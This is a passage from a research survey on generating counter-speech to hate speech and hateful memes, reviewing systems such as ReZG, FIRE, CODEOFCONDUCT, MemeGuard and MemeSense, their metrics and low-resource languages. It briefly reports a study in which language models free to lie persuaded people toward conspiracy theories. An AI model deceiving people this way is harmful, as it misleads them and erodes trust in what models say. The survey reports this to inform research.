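In *ReZG*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2023) try to generate specific replies about groups that are absent from a model's training data. In their example of the problem, a post calls women childlike, and a model trained without replies about women suggests calling people by their names instead of their gender.

ReZG borrows arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Jiang and colleagues collected about 2,800 posts and 63,000 opposing comments, leaving out comments with more down-votes than up-votes. For each hateful post, the system finds the 30 forum posts with the most similar stance, since comments that oppose those posts probably oppose the hateful one too. It keeps ten of the comments, splits them into sentences, and scores each sentence s against the hateful post x:

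FIT(s, x) = exp(L(x + "However, I disagree." + s))

L is the language model's cross-entropy on the joined text, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. A low score means that the sentence follows naturally from the post and the disagreement. The system keeps the ten sentences with the lowest scores.

The generator, GPT2-XL, has no training on counter-speech. It starts from the retrieved sentences and revises the draft under three constraints: overlap with those sentences, a classifier's estimate that the draft opposes the post, and fluency. The classifier's estimate has twice the weight of each of the other two.

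On 352 hateful posts from the expert-written part of Multitarget-CONAN, ReZG scored 28.0 for relevance and successfully countered 92.0 percent of posts. The best alternative, GPT2-XL with the same "However, I disagree" prompt but no retrieval, scored 26.0 and 87.5 percent. Both measures favour ReZG's design, because relevance is a BM25 score, which rewards a reply for reusing the post's words, and the success rate comes from a classifier that shares training data with the one that steers the generator. The results suggest that retrieval makes replies about unfamiliar groups more specific, but they don't test accuracy. The retrieved text comes from forum comments that users up-voted but nobody verified.

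### Documents from the UN and the EU

In *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025) chose their sources for authority. They collected 32,792 documents from the United Nations and EU institutions, dated 2000 to 2025, and split them into about 3.2 million paragraphs. For each post, the system retrieves three paragraphs, summarises them with a language model, and writes a reply of at most two sentences. Coverage is uneven, with 8,040 documents in the UN part under "women" but only 178 under "Jews" and 164 under "LGBT+".

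Damo and colleagues tried BM25 and two embedding models for retrieval and used the strongest, BGE-M3, in their human evaluation. Twenty-six volunteers rated nine replies to each of ten hateful posts, giving 2,340 evaluations. For each post, one reply came from Multitarget-CONAN and the other eight came from four language models, each with and without retrieval. The table gives average factuality on a scale from 1 to 3 and the share of evaluations in which the volunteer judged the reply effective.

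| Model | Factuality without retrieval | Factuality with retrieval | Effective without retrieval | Effective with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.14 | 2.50 | 66% | 76% |
| Command-R 7B | 1.85 | 2.25 | 46% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.77 | 2.16 | 42% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.89 | 2.41 | 57% | 73% |

Retrieval helped every model on both measures, which is good evidence that people like the added detail but weaker evidence of accuracy. Factuality here means adding accurate information, so a reply with no facts scores low even if it contains nothing false, and a rater may reward a confidently stated statistic without knowing whether it is right. The sample of ten posts is also small. In a separate test on 80 posts, AI judges saw almost no gain in persuasiveness, scoring replies 4.73 out of 5 without evidence and 4.75 with three paragraphs of it. Their conciseness scores fell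 from 4.43 to 3.74.

Raters who belonged to at least one of the groups attacked in the ten posts found fewer replies effective than other raters did. On average, they rated 43 percent of replies effective without retrieval and 68 percent with it, compared with 53 and 71 percent for other raters. The comparison is rough because it counts a woman, for example, as a member of a targeted group even when she is rating a reply to a post about Muslims.

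### Web searches for some posts only

FIRE, the 2026 system from Nath and colleagues, retrieves evidence as well as demonstrations. The model that labels the type of hate also writes a search query. If the label is misinformation, stereotype or conspiracy theory, the system searches the web and passes the results to the model that writes the reply. It skips the search if the label is dehumanising language or plain disgust.

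The 30 raters who preferred FIRE to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B also preferred it to HiPPrO in 94 to 97 percent of comparisons, depending on the criterion, and to CoARL, a 2024 system from Hengle and colleagues, in 96 to 98 percent. They did not compare FIRE with a version without web search, so we can't tell from these win rates how much the evidence contributed.

FIRE scored 0.969 on an automatic measure of factuality with web search and 0.832 without it. Removing the analysis step while keeping the search lowered the score much further, to 0.62. Web search apparently helps little unless the system first identifies the kind of claim it is answering.

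### How often are the facts invented?

Most automatic checks measure whether a reply agrees with a given text, not whether it is true. A common tool is an entailment model, which estimates the probability that the evidence supports a reply, contradicts it or does neither. For GPT-4o-mini with the best retriever, Damo and colleagues report average probabilities of 31 percent for support, 4 percent for contradiction and 65 percent for neither. "Neither" could include a harmless appeal such as "everyone deserves respect" or an invented statistic on a subject that the evidence doesn't mention. Damo and colleagues warn that the check doesn't directly measure invented facts, but they later cite it as showing "very low hallucination rates".

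FIRE's factuality score has a related weakness. It compares every reply with evidence stored for that post, which the models without retrieval were not given, so a reply that uses a different true fact can score badly.

The CATCH-ME tests separate model errors from search errors. Bonaldi and colleagues had Qwen3 8B write replies with no evidence, with five retrieved passages, or with the passages the experts had marked as correct. GPT-4.1 mini then scored the replies from 1 to 5.

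| Evidence supplied | Faithfulness to the correct evidence | Relevance to the post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70 | 4.71 |
| Retrieved passages | 3.14 | 4.51 |
| Correct passages | 4.12 | 4.54 |

Replies written from retrieved passages scored 4.50 for faithfulness to those passages, so the model mostly kept to what it received. But the search often returned passages other than the experts' evidence. Some of these may have supported a good reply, so the score of 3.14 could overstate the problem. Relevance fell slightly whenever the model had evidence to include.

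None of these scores measures the share of replies that contain an invented fact. To find that out, people would have to check every factual claim in each reply. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, came closer by asking 23 fact-checkers and charity workers to check 324 replies against their source documents. GPT-4o mini had written the replies from fact-checking articles, charity reports, or both. The experts left about 40 percent of the replies unchanged. The remaining 60 percent is not an error rate, because many of the edits concerned style or missing context.

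Retrieval can make a model less likely to invent facts, but the sources can introduce other errors. Nath and colleagues audited 100 pieces of evidence from FIRE's web searches and found that 58 came from institutional or academic sites, 34 from mainstream sites such as Wikipedia, 6 from social media and similar platforms, and 2 from doubtful sources. Most of the evidence came from respectable sites, but such sites can still carry an old figure or a passage that doesn't answer the post.

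Replies that use old material are less useful when they leave out the date. In the study by Martone and colleagues, one post claimed that Barack Obama supported strict border checks. The generated reply correctly conceded that Obama had expressed concerns about immigration. An expert added that this was in 2005, when he was a senator, because readers need the date to judge how much his statement matters today.

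A passage can also be true and current but fail to refute the claim. One of the five worked examples that Nath and colleagues gave to the few-shot models responds to a claim that the Democratic Party's mission is to destroy the United States. The evidence is the party's own description of its mission. Someone who suspects a party of hiding its aims is unlikely to accept its own account of them, but an entailment model would still mark the reply as supported.

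### Does a reply need facts?

Many hateful posts contain no factual claim to check. In the dataset behind FIRE, 24 percent of the posts are dehumanising, 27 percent express disgust or opinion without a factual claim, and only 12 percent are misinformation. Annotators labelled a post as dehumanising even if it also contained a false claim, which lowers the share labelled misinformation. Nath and colleagues also left out posts of fewer than five words, which raises that share because such short posts rarely contain a claim. A statistic doesn't answer someone who calls refugees parasites, so FIRE's designers were sensible to make the search conditional.

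Facts alone may fall short even when a post contains a false claim. Every post in the study by Martone and colleagues combined a false claim with a stereotype. After the experts had edited the replies, 37 crowd workers rated them from a bystander's point of view, on a five-point scale from "no attempt made" to "very good". Replies based on fact-checks averaged 3.37 for correcting the claim but only 1.96 for promoting empathy with the group. Replies based on charity reports averaged 2.43 for correction and 2.96 for empathy. Replies that combined both kinds of source and guidance did well on both measures, averaging 3.46 and 2.91.

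The combined replies also scored highest on average for discouraging others from agreeing with the post, at 3.13, against 2.88 for fact-checks and 2.71 for charity reports. Martone and colleagues conclude that the combination beats fact-checks on this measure, but the significance test they report compares the combination with charity reports. The raters also agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.25). Experiments that compare how factual and empathic replies affect behaviour are a stronger test than these ratings.

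Another drawback of rebuttals is that they tend to repeat the claim. Fact-checkers who edited GPT-4o mini's replies removed the words "claim" and "false" most often, because the model kept writing "the claim that... is false". Repeating the claim may matter little directly below the original post, where readers have just seen it, but could spread it further if someone shares the reply on its own. The filtered reply about the charity's car reduces this risk by opening with what is true.

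How the facts reach people may also matter. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments with Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025. Talking with a language model reduced those beliefs compared with controls, who either read a static fact sheet or discussed something unrelated with a model. A single reply under a hateful post is more like the fact sheet than the conversation. The results may not carry over to hateful posts, though, because the participants had agreed to talk and were not necessarily hateful.

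Persuasion doesn't require true facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it and was free to lie. The models could substantially strengthen or weaken belief in the conspiracy, and truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it. A reply can therefore be rated informative or convincing when its claims are false, so the claims need to be checked separately.

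## What can be done in languages with little data?

A few hundred replies written by native speakers can greatly improve a model. Native speakers also need to check the output, because even a fluent translation may make no sense to local readers. Researchers have tried four main ways to make up for the shortage of data, and many projects combine them.

| Approach | What it needs | What it assumes |
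|---|---|---|
| Translate an English dataset | A translation system, and preferably people to correct it | The posts and replies make sense in the new setting |
| Prompt a multilingual model, with a few local examples if there are any | A model that already writes the language well | The model knows the local slurs, groups and manners, or can pick them up from the examples |
| Transfer from a related language | Pairs in that language | Speakers of both languages face similar hatred and answer it in similar ways |
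| Grow a small seed set | A capable model and patient native-speaking reviewers | The new pairs add variety, and the reviewers catch the bad ones |

### Translation and transfer in Bengali and Hindi

Careful translation needs people as well as software. *Basque and Spanish Counter Narrative Generation* (2024) describes CONAN-EUS, a version of *CONAN* for which professionals corrected machine translations from English. A project that can't afford professional correction might hope that uncorrected translations are good enough.

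For *Low-Resource Counterspeech Generation for Indic Languages* (2024), Das, Pandey and colleagues built a dataset of 5,062 abusive posts with replies, 2,460 in Bengali and 2,602 in Hindi. Many of the posts came from Twitter, and eleven native speakers wrote the replies. The researchers then fine-tuned several models, all old by now: versions of GPT-2 for each language, the multilingual models mT5 and BLOOM, and two relatives of mT5 specialised for Bengali (BanglaT5) or Hindi (docT5query).

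Each model learned from one of three sources: real pairs in its own language, pairs translated from the other Indian language with Google Translate, or Multitarget-CONAN, translated from English with the same tool. Annotators then read 50 replies from each version and marked those they would edit and use.

| Language and model | Real pairs | Translated from the related language | Translated from English |
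|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali, GPT-2 | 74% | 60% | 1% |
| Bengali, mT5 | 90% | 54% | 12% |
| Bengali, BanglaT5 | 88% | 32% | 1% |
| Bengali, BLOOM | 90% | 36% | 10% |
| Hindi, GPT-2 | 72% | 4% | 6% |
| Hindi, mT5 | 92% | 58% | 16% |
| Hindi, docT5query | 60% | 82% | 23% |
| Hindi, BLOOM | 94% | 12% | 17% |

Uncorrected translations from English worked badly in every case. Hindi pairs did much better for all four Bengali models, but Bengali pairs did much better for only two of the four Hindi models. Das and colleagues attribute the advantage to the similarity between the two languages, which are both Indo-Aryan and place the verb last, and to the Western setting of the English data.

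The experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation. The Bengali pairs, the Hindi pairs and the test posts all came from the same project, with the same guidelines for writers. A model trained on translated Hindi pairs had therefore already seen the kind of post and reply it was tested on, regardless of how similar the grammar of the two languages is. An English dataset written to the same guidelines would distinguish between the two explanations.

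Adding a few real pairs to the translated data helped a lot. After training on translated English, mT5 scored 0.095 in Bengali on ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a reply shares with the reference. Adding 100 real Bengali pairs raised the score to 0.171, and adding 200 raised it to 0.178, the same as with the full training set of about 1,700 real pairs. Starting from translated Hindi and adding 200 real pairs gave 0.177, so the source language hardly mattered by then. BanglaT5 gained less and stayed well below its score with the full set. Das and colleagues report no human ratings for these versions. They also report no model trained on the 200 pairs alone, so the translated data may have contributed very little.

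One Bengali example shows what can go wrong without real pairs. A post used a slur for Hindus and promised a final reckoning with them. The mT5 version trained only on translated Hindi replied, "If you do not use such words, it can lead to more violence." With 200 real pairs, it asked the author not to use harsh language. The second reply at least opposes the post, but it objects only to the language and ignores the threat.

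The annotators' choices also don't show that BLOOM gave nearly the same reply to every Bengali post. Its replies scored 0.014 for diversity on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.549 for BanglaT5. Annotators would still have used 90 percent of BLOOM's replies, because a bland request for respectful language fits most abusive posts.

### Prompting without local training data

Das and colleagues gave ChatGPT a one-line instruction and no examples. Annotators would have used 62 percent of its Bengali replies and 54 percent of its Hindi ones, lower shares than for any model fine-tuned on real pairs of hateful posts and replies. They also shortened the Hindi replies they chose by about 40 percent.

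Prompting did much better in the 2025 shared task that Huawei's HW-TSC system entered. Bonaldi, Vallecillo-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) report in *The First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation at COLING 2025* that three teams that did not fine-tune the models writing their replies finished in the top four in each of the task's four languages.

*CODEOFCONDUCT at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (Bennie, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that won in Basque in a competition that also covered English, Italian and Spanish. Basque has no known living relatives and far less written text than the other three languages. The team's three Basque entries took the top three places, and its system came second in Italian and third in English and Spanish. The team used none of the 396 training pairs available for each language.

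Instead, the system searches for replies that an AI judge likes. It starts from the background sentences supplied with each hateful post and makes variants by adding random words, some of them from the post itself. JudgeLM, or a separate judge for Basque, gives each variant c a score E(c). The system then draws the variants it will keep, with probability

P(c) = T^E(c) / Σ T^E(c′)

where the sum runs over all the current variants. With T = 2, a variant that scores 9 is twice as likely to survive as one that scores 8. With T = 4, it is four times as likely. A low T therefore keeps weaker variants in play, in case they lead somewhere better. Language models write new replies from the survivors, the judge scores those, and the cycle repeats until a reply reaches the target score or the rounds run out. This produced 6,915 replies to 400 posts. In a final tournament, the judge compared the best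 six replies to each post in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders because AI judges can favour a position.

The win in Basque is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bennie and colleagues selected their replies using scoring code from the organisers, who then ranked the entries with the same kind of judge. The official judge also ranked the human-written reference replies below those of four systems in Basque. The systems may have written better Basque replies than people, but the official ranking can't show that because no Basque speakers took part in it. The team's fourth-choice Basque replies also scored higher as a set than its second-choice ones, which is another reason for caution. Bennie and colleagues say that the judges may miss cultural nuance and language-specific expressions.

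The method needs no training pairs, but it does need a lot of computing power. Processing 100 posts takes about ten hours on an Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre chip, or about six minutes per post. Few charities could afford to use it on large numbers of posts.

### Describing the stereotype in the prompt

A cheaper way to improve a prompt is to tell the model what kind of generalisation it has to answer. Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, call this "scope-conditioned" generation and test it in English, Spanish and Italian. Scope means how strongly a post ties a trait to a group, and it has three values:

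- Universal claims allow no exceptions, as in "every migrant steals".
- Majority claims are statistical or loosely general, as in "migrants steal".
- Essentialist claims make the trait inborn or fixed, as in "stealing is in their blood".

The distinction matters because each claim is open to different objections. A single example of an honest migrant refutes the first, but someone who holds the second will call that person an exception. A crime statistic might answer the second but not the third.

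Three native speakers per language annotated 496 posts for scope, for the type of trait (such as criminality or low intelligence), and for whether the hatred and the stereotype were explicit. The models then wrote replies using the post alone or the post with a one-sentence statement of the stereotype, the annotations, or both. Three native speakers per language rated replies to 25 posts by Ministral, the model that AI judges scored highest. The table shows the average rating across six qualities, on a scale from 1 to 5.

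| Language | Post only | With stereotype sentence | With annotations | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.89 | 3.64 | 4.53 | 4.63 |
| Spanish | 3.57 | 3.60 | 4.43 | 4.34 |
| Italian | 3.82 | 3.56 | 4.21 | 4.68 |

The annotations helped in all three languages, while the stereotype sentence did little by itself. When raters picked their favourite reply, they most often chose the version with both in every language, with 58 of 75 votes in Italian. But the study only tested the annotations together, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from scope. People also supplied the annotations, whereas a live system would have to predict them and would sometimes be wrong.

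Wording from the labels can also end up in the reply. One Italian post used a crude insult for any woman who wants an abortion. The reply written with both kinds of help denied that such women are "criminals", though the post had not called them that. The word probably came from the trait label "Moral and Criminal Threat", and the reply exposes bystanders to a new accusation.

Damo and colleagues call Spanish and Italian "low resource", but these languages are short only of labelled pairs, so the results may not hold for a language that the model writes poorly. Llamantino for Italian and Salamandra for Spanish got lower scores from the AI judges than the multilingual models in every condition, which suggests that a model specialised for one language is not automatically the better choice.

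### Growing a seed set with reviewers

If no suitable dataset exists in any related language, a project can write or collect a few pairs and have a model produce more, as Fanton and colleagues did in English. Prasannan, Kumaresan and colleagues (2025) did this for Malayalam, which has over 35 million speakers, in *Counter-speech generation for homophobic and transphobic social media content in Malayalam*. A Tamil project similarly expanded 220 pairs to 5,000 and then added retrieval.

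The Malayalam project began with 100 hateful comments from social media. Two volunteers matched each with a suitable reply from the same collection, and two more checked the matches. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) then generated new pairs in four rounds, with the pairs already accepted as examples, until the set reached 5,100. Two native speakers reviewed each round for naturalness, clarity and consistency, and another two did a final check. Preparing the first 100 pairs took a week, and the reviewing took two months.

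Prasannan and colleagues measured quality by how many pairs reviewers accepted, how heavily they edited them, and how varied the pairs were. The share accepted unchanged rose from 2.9 percent in the first round to 5.2 percent in the last, and the amount of editing fell. But the share discarded rose from 48 to 61 percent, though the researchers had expected it to fall. The model was not clearly improving, and most of the quality came from reviewers discarding pairs.

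The argument for using reviewers is that they make the replies more varied. When ChatGPT produced 5,100 pairs without them, only 159 of the replies were distinct, compared with 3,639 in the reviewed set. Even so, the second and third rounds added no new words to the replies' vocabulary, so the model was mostly rearranging what it had already written. About two-thirds of the final vocabulary first appeared in the last and largest round.

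Prasannan and colleagues then built a chatbot that retrieves earlier replies, keeps those that oppose the post and read fluently, and gives them to a small Llama model as context. The retrieved replies serve more as demonstrations than as evidence. On automatic metrics, the chatbot's output scored 0.535 for relevance and 0.443 for novelty, which the researchers call moderate and weak, respectively. A classifier rated the replies as opposing the hate with almost complete certainty, but no human ratings of the chatbot confirm this.

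The chatbot had particular trouble with Malayalam typed in Latin letters, which is common on social media and has no standard spelling. It failed to match "entha cheyya" with "entha cheyyendathu", though both mean "what to do". It also misread the stance of "avark marriage right illa", which mixes English and Malayalam to say that a group has no right to marry. A seed set written in clean Malayalam script would not have revealed these failures.

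Human checking can also show when an AI judge is unreliable. For *PANDA* (Bennie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), some of the CODEOFCONDUCT team used a similar method of generating and judging to build a Chinese dataset of 2,974 pairs, which annotators then verified. The paper reports that AI judges have clear limits when scoring replies in Chinese, which is a reason to doubt the Basque result until Basque speakers have read the replies.

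### Does a reply carry over between cultures?

The dataset for the 2025 shared task contains a reply that plainly does not carry over into other languages. In the English original, someone insults Jews and demands laws to ban their religion "from our land". The reply begins, "The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, but it also protects freedom of religion." DeepL translated this into Italian and Spanish, the Basque government's translator Itzuli translated it into Basque, and experts corrected the results. All three versions still cite the First Amendment (*il Primo Emendamento*, *la Primera Enmienda*, *Lehen Zuzenketak*).

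The translations are accurate, but they refer to the US First Amendment, which has no force in Italy or Spain. Someone there who wants to ban a religion can correctly dismiss the argument for that reason. Both countries protect religious freedom in their own constitutions, and a local writer would have cited those. The problem began before translation, because the background sentences came from English-language news and Wikipedia.

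An error like this also affects the scoring. The faulty reply serves as the reference, so a system that repeats its American argument in Basque scores higher on ROUGE-L and BLEU than one that cites the right constitution. Scoring against a multilingual dataset made by translation can therefore favor replies based on another country's laws or arguments.

Transfer between closely related languages, such as Bengali and Hindi, has to account for the fact that relations between groups can differ where each is spoken. Hindus are a minority in Bangladesh, where the main language is Bengali, and the majority in India, where Hindi is the most common language. A reply that defends Hindus as a vulnerable minority could be appropriate in Dhaka but sound like majority grievance in Delhi.

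Slurs and coded words are another obstacle. Das and colleagues had to explain to their readers that "Malaun" is an offensive word for Hindus, and a system without this information may classify their example as only a vague remark about settling accounts. *PANDA* describes Chinese internet slang that disguises hatred, and also censorship that affects which posts researchers can collect.

Politeness is hard to translate either way. English has a single "you", while Hindi speakers choose between familiar and respectful forms. One abusive Hindi post addresses the actress Swara Bhaskar with the familiar *tu*, which adds to the contempt but is lost in English. A system translating an English reply into Hindi has to choose a form that the English doesn't specify. There is also no single Indian standard to follow. The guidelines for the Bengali and Hindi writers allowed sarcasm and shaming, while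 the Malayalam guidelines banned sarcasm and told writers to avoid religious and political triggers.

Translation can change even the hateful post itself. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* uses Italian and Spanish translations of the same English posts, yet its annotators found implicit hatred in 41 of the English versions, 73 of the Italian and 167 of the Spanish. Differences in how strictly the annotators judged the posts may explain some of that gap, and those working in Spanish agreed with one another least. But if translation turned some open insults into insinuations, a reply that denounces the insult would confuse Spanish readers.

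## How are intervention responses to hateful memes generated?

In most systems, one model explains the meme's meaning and another writes the message, sometimes with examples to imitate. The examples bring the messages much closer to the reference replies, but probably largely by showing the model how those replies are worded. The three main systems are MemeGuard, MemeSense and PEST, and all use models that are now old. None of their tests measured whether a message stops anyone from sharing a meme.

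### Why memes are harder than text

The harm in a meme often lies in the combination of picture and words. For example, the caption "Free housing tour" is harmful on a photograph of a crowded dinghy but would be harmless on a picture of a show flat, and the same photograph could illustrate a news report. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), a widely used detection dataset, tests for this with "benign confounders", which are copies of a hateful meme made harmless by changing the picture or caption. In one mild illustration, "love the way you smell today" is an insult on a picture of a skunk but a compliment on a picture of roses. A system that reads only the caption can't tell the two apart.

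Many memes also depend on knowledge that is in neither the picture nor the caption. According to *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026), some make sense only to people who share a subculture, and most datasets omit the surrounding posts, which may supply the missing context. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined the justifications that vision-language models gave and found that models can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Faulty reasoning may go unnoticed in a system that only deletes memes, but an intervention has to explain the reason to the person who wants to post.

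Written interventions are scarce. Detection datasets label thousands of memes but don't explain why each label applies. *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (2023) introduced HatReD, which adds explanations of why memes are hateful, but these aren't addressed to someone who is about to share a meme. *MemeGuard* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first dataset of memes with human-written interventions, ICMM (Intervening Cyberbullying in Multimodal Memes). It has 1,000 memes in either English or a mixture of Hindi and English. Three computer science students wrote the replies after four rounds of training with experts. Each reply took six to eight minutes to write and two or three more to check.

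The students followed a two-sentence format, with one sentence addressing the specific meme and the other making a general supporting statement, such as an appeal to treat people with kindness. The general sentence is slightly longer on average (16.3 against 14.7, presumably in words), so more than half of a typical reference reply could appear under almost any meme.

### MemeGuard: describe, filter, write

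MemeGuard is designed to help the model that writes the intervention understand the meme better. It uses no demonstrations and does not learn from the ICMM replies.

The process starts with VLMeme, a version of the early vision-language model MiniGPT-4 that Jha and colleagues fine-tuned on meme captions. VLMeme describes the meme and then answers four questions about the meme's bias, stereotypes, "toxicity and hate", and claims. The questions presuppose that the meme has these features, so the method suits memes that someone has already judged harmful.

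VLMeme's answers can wander, so MemeGuard splits them into sentences and filters them. A model called ImageBind turns each sentence s and the meme M into vectors in a shared space, and MemeGuard keeps the sentence if

cos(enc(s), enc(M)) > 0.5

This removes sentences that have little to do with the picture, but it could also remove the most useful ones. For the dinghy, "People in life jackets sit in a crowded boat" may well be closer to the image than "The caption suggests that refugees come for free housing", but the second sentence is the one needed to write the intervention.

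Finally, a general language model receives the remaining sentences and the words in the meme, and writes the intervention. It is not given the image, so it cannot correct a mistaken description.

Jha and colleagues tested the steps separately with five language models. Three people rated replies from the best two models on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows the ratings for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adequacy is how well a reply reflects the stereotype in the meme.

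| What GPT-3.5 Turbo received | Adequacy | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the meme only | 3.60 | 3.32 |
| Words and MiniGPT-4's answers | 3.82 | 3.47 |
| Words and VLMeme's answers | 3.95 | 3.91 |
| Words and VLMeme's filtered answers | 4.16 | 3.97 |
| (Human-written replies) | 4.87 | 4.46 |

Most of the gain in persuasiveness came from the descriptions, and the filter added only 0.06. The smaller model, FLAN-T5, rose only from 2.16 to 2.24. The figures for human-written replies match the scores annotators gave one another's work, so they may be generous. The persuasiveness scores also reflect only the raters' impressions.

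Models can still misread a meme when they are given a description of it. One meme jokes that girls called Naina, a name that means "eyes" in Hindi, have eyes that don't work. Even with VLMeme's filtered answers, FLAN-T5 replied that it saw no hate in the meme. GPT-3.5 Turbo objected to judging people by their "appearance or accessories", as if the joke were about glasses. The human reply objects to making fun of a name or a physical ability.

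### MemeSense: demonstrations turned into vectors

*MemeSense* (Adak, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) does use demonstrations, but it trains the system so that it no longer needs them in the prompt. The dataset has 484 memes whose harm is implicit, many of them without text. Most are not hateful in the usual sense. Of the fifteen categories of broken social norms, which can overlap, inappropriate humour covers 251 memes, vulgarity 135 and hate speech only 23.

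MemeSense works in three stages:

1. **Predicting the norms.** A fine-tuned version of LLaVA, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, describes the meme and names the norms it breaks, such as misogyny or religious sensitivity.
2. **Retrieving demonstrations.** For each training meme, the system picks one, two or four others. It can choose them at random, by shared norms, by similar images, or by norms and images together.
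3. **Distilling their effect.** The system learns one vector for each layer of the model that writes the intervention, and these vectors replace the demonstrations.

The idea behind the last stage comes from Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *LIVE*, who worked on questions about images. In each attention step, a token of the new query x takes a weighted average of information from the tokens around it. If demonstrations D come before the query, the result splits into two parts:

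attention(D and x) = μ · h(D) + (1 − μ) · h(x)

Here h(x) is the token's attention output from the query alone, h(D) is its attention output from the demonstrations alone, and μ is the share of its attention on the demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore shift the model's internal state, and a learned vector can imitate this shift.

The imitation is only approximate because μ and h(D) depend on the query, whereas the learned vector is the same for every query. The vector can best capture what the demonstrations do in every case, such as setting the format of the answer.

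Adak and colleagues apply this to Idefics2, an open model with 8 billion parameters. At each layer ℓ they change the output M_ℓ to

M′_ℓ = M_ℓ + α_ℓ · v_ℓ

where v_ℓ is the learned vector and α_ℓ is a learned number that sets its strength. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = KL( P(reply | meme, demonstrations; M) ‖ P(reply | meme; M′) ) + γ · ( −Σ log P(reference reply | meme; M′) )

The first term compares the original model M, which is given the demonstrations, with the altered model M′, which isn't. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their predictions are. Suppose M predicts "restricted" as the next word with 80 percent probability and "shared" with 20 percent, while M′ gives each 50 percent. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19, and it falls to zero when the predictions match. The second term rewards M′ for making the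 reference reply probable. Adak and colleagues give it half the weight of the first by setting γ to 0.5.

The second term also makes MemeSense closer to very light fine-tuning than to a few-shot method in the usual sense, because the vectors are trained on the reference replies to all 299 training memes. The method's main attraction is that it needs less computation. In the original experiments by Peng and colleagues, using the vectors took about one twenty-fifth of the computation of a prompt with 32 demonstrations. In one test, the model answered 58.5 percent of questions correctly with the vectors and 56.2 percent with the prompt.

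### Why similarity falls from 0.78 to 0.31

Adak and colleagues scored replies by their similarity in meaning to a reference, using the cosine between embeddings. They tested the system on their own memes and on ICMM.

| Method | Own memes without text | Own memes with text | ICMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| MemeGuard | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Few-shot prompting, random demonstrations | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
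| Few-shot prompting, demonstrations with the same norms | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| MemeSense, norms and images together | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| The same, but given random norms | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.27 |

MemeSense leads everywhere, but its scores of 0.71 and 0.78 fall to 0.31 on ICMM. One likely reason is who wrote the references. For the MemeSense dataset it was GPT-4o, in response to a prompt that asked it to justify why an inappropriate meme "should not be posted publicly". Its replies often repeat that phrase, followed by "due to its" and a list of faults. MemeSense learned to write the same way. For the ICMM memes, trained students wrote the references to their own two-sentence recipe. (Adak and colleagues call the ICMM replies crowdsourced, but Jha and colleagues had ruled out crowd workers, partly because of evidence that many were using language models.)

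For an ICMM meme that jokes about a school shooting, the MemeSense and human replies make the same criticism but are written quite differently. MemeSense's reply says the meme shouldn't be posted publicly because it trivialises a serious issue and may distress people who have lived through something similar. The human reply calls such jokes insensitive and asks people to think about the effect of their words.

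Style may not explain the whole gap. ICMM contains cyberbullying memes, some partly in Hindi, and MemeSense may interpret them less well. Adak and colleagues report no human ratings that would distinguish good replies in an unfamiliar style from bad replies.

The last row of the table shows what happened when Adak and colleagues gave MemeSense randomly chosen norms, so that it might be told that a vulgar meme was about substance abuse. Similarity on their own memes fell by only 0.07 to 0.09, and the replies still scored well above those from few-shot prompting. A measure that changes so little when the stated fault is wrong probably depends heavily on wording, although the model could still see the image and may often have found the right fault anyway.

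Errors in predicting norms did matter for detecting harm. Among 51 memes without text, MemeSense classified six harmful ones as safe, and in five of those cases the norm predictor had failed. For example, it had labelled one vulgar meme a matter of cultural sensitivity.

### PEST: small models write the demonstrations

MemeGuard and MemeSense start from memes that people have already judged harmful, but a platform has to find those memes first. *PEST* (Rizwan, Swain and colleagues, 2026), first posted as *See, Explain, and Intervene*, uses one model to classify a meme, explain the classification and, if the meme is hateful, write an intervention.

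They fine-tune PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to fill in what labelled memes lack, because labelled memes are plentiful but written interventions are not. One copy writes captions, another writes explanations, and a third part of the system names the broken norms and then writes interventions. The caption model is trained on 5,828 memes and the explanation model on 8,370, but the part that writes interventions is trained on only the 299 training memes in MemeSense.

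These small models annotate a large store of labelled memes in advance. When a new meme arrives, PEST uses the SigLIP image model to retrieve the two, four or eight stored memes with the most similar images. A larger model then receives the new meme and its caption, along with the retrieved memes and their labels, captions, explanations and interventions. Text systems retrieve demonstrations in a similar way, but in PEST most of the example replies are machine-written.

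The test memes come from the Hateful Memes dataset and from MAMI, a dataset about misogyny. Six researchers wrote reference explanations and interventions for these memes. The table shows how scores for GPT-4o and InternVL3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, changed when the number of demonstrations went from zero to eight. The detection column gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, and the other columns give similarity to the references.

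| Model and test set | Detection | Explanation | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, Hateful Memes | 65.1 → 70.3 | 0.51 → 0.64 | 0.32 → 0.78 |
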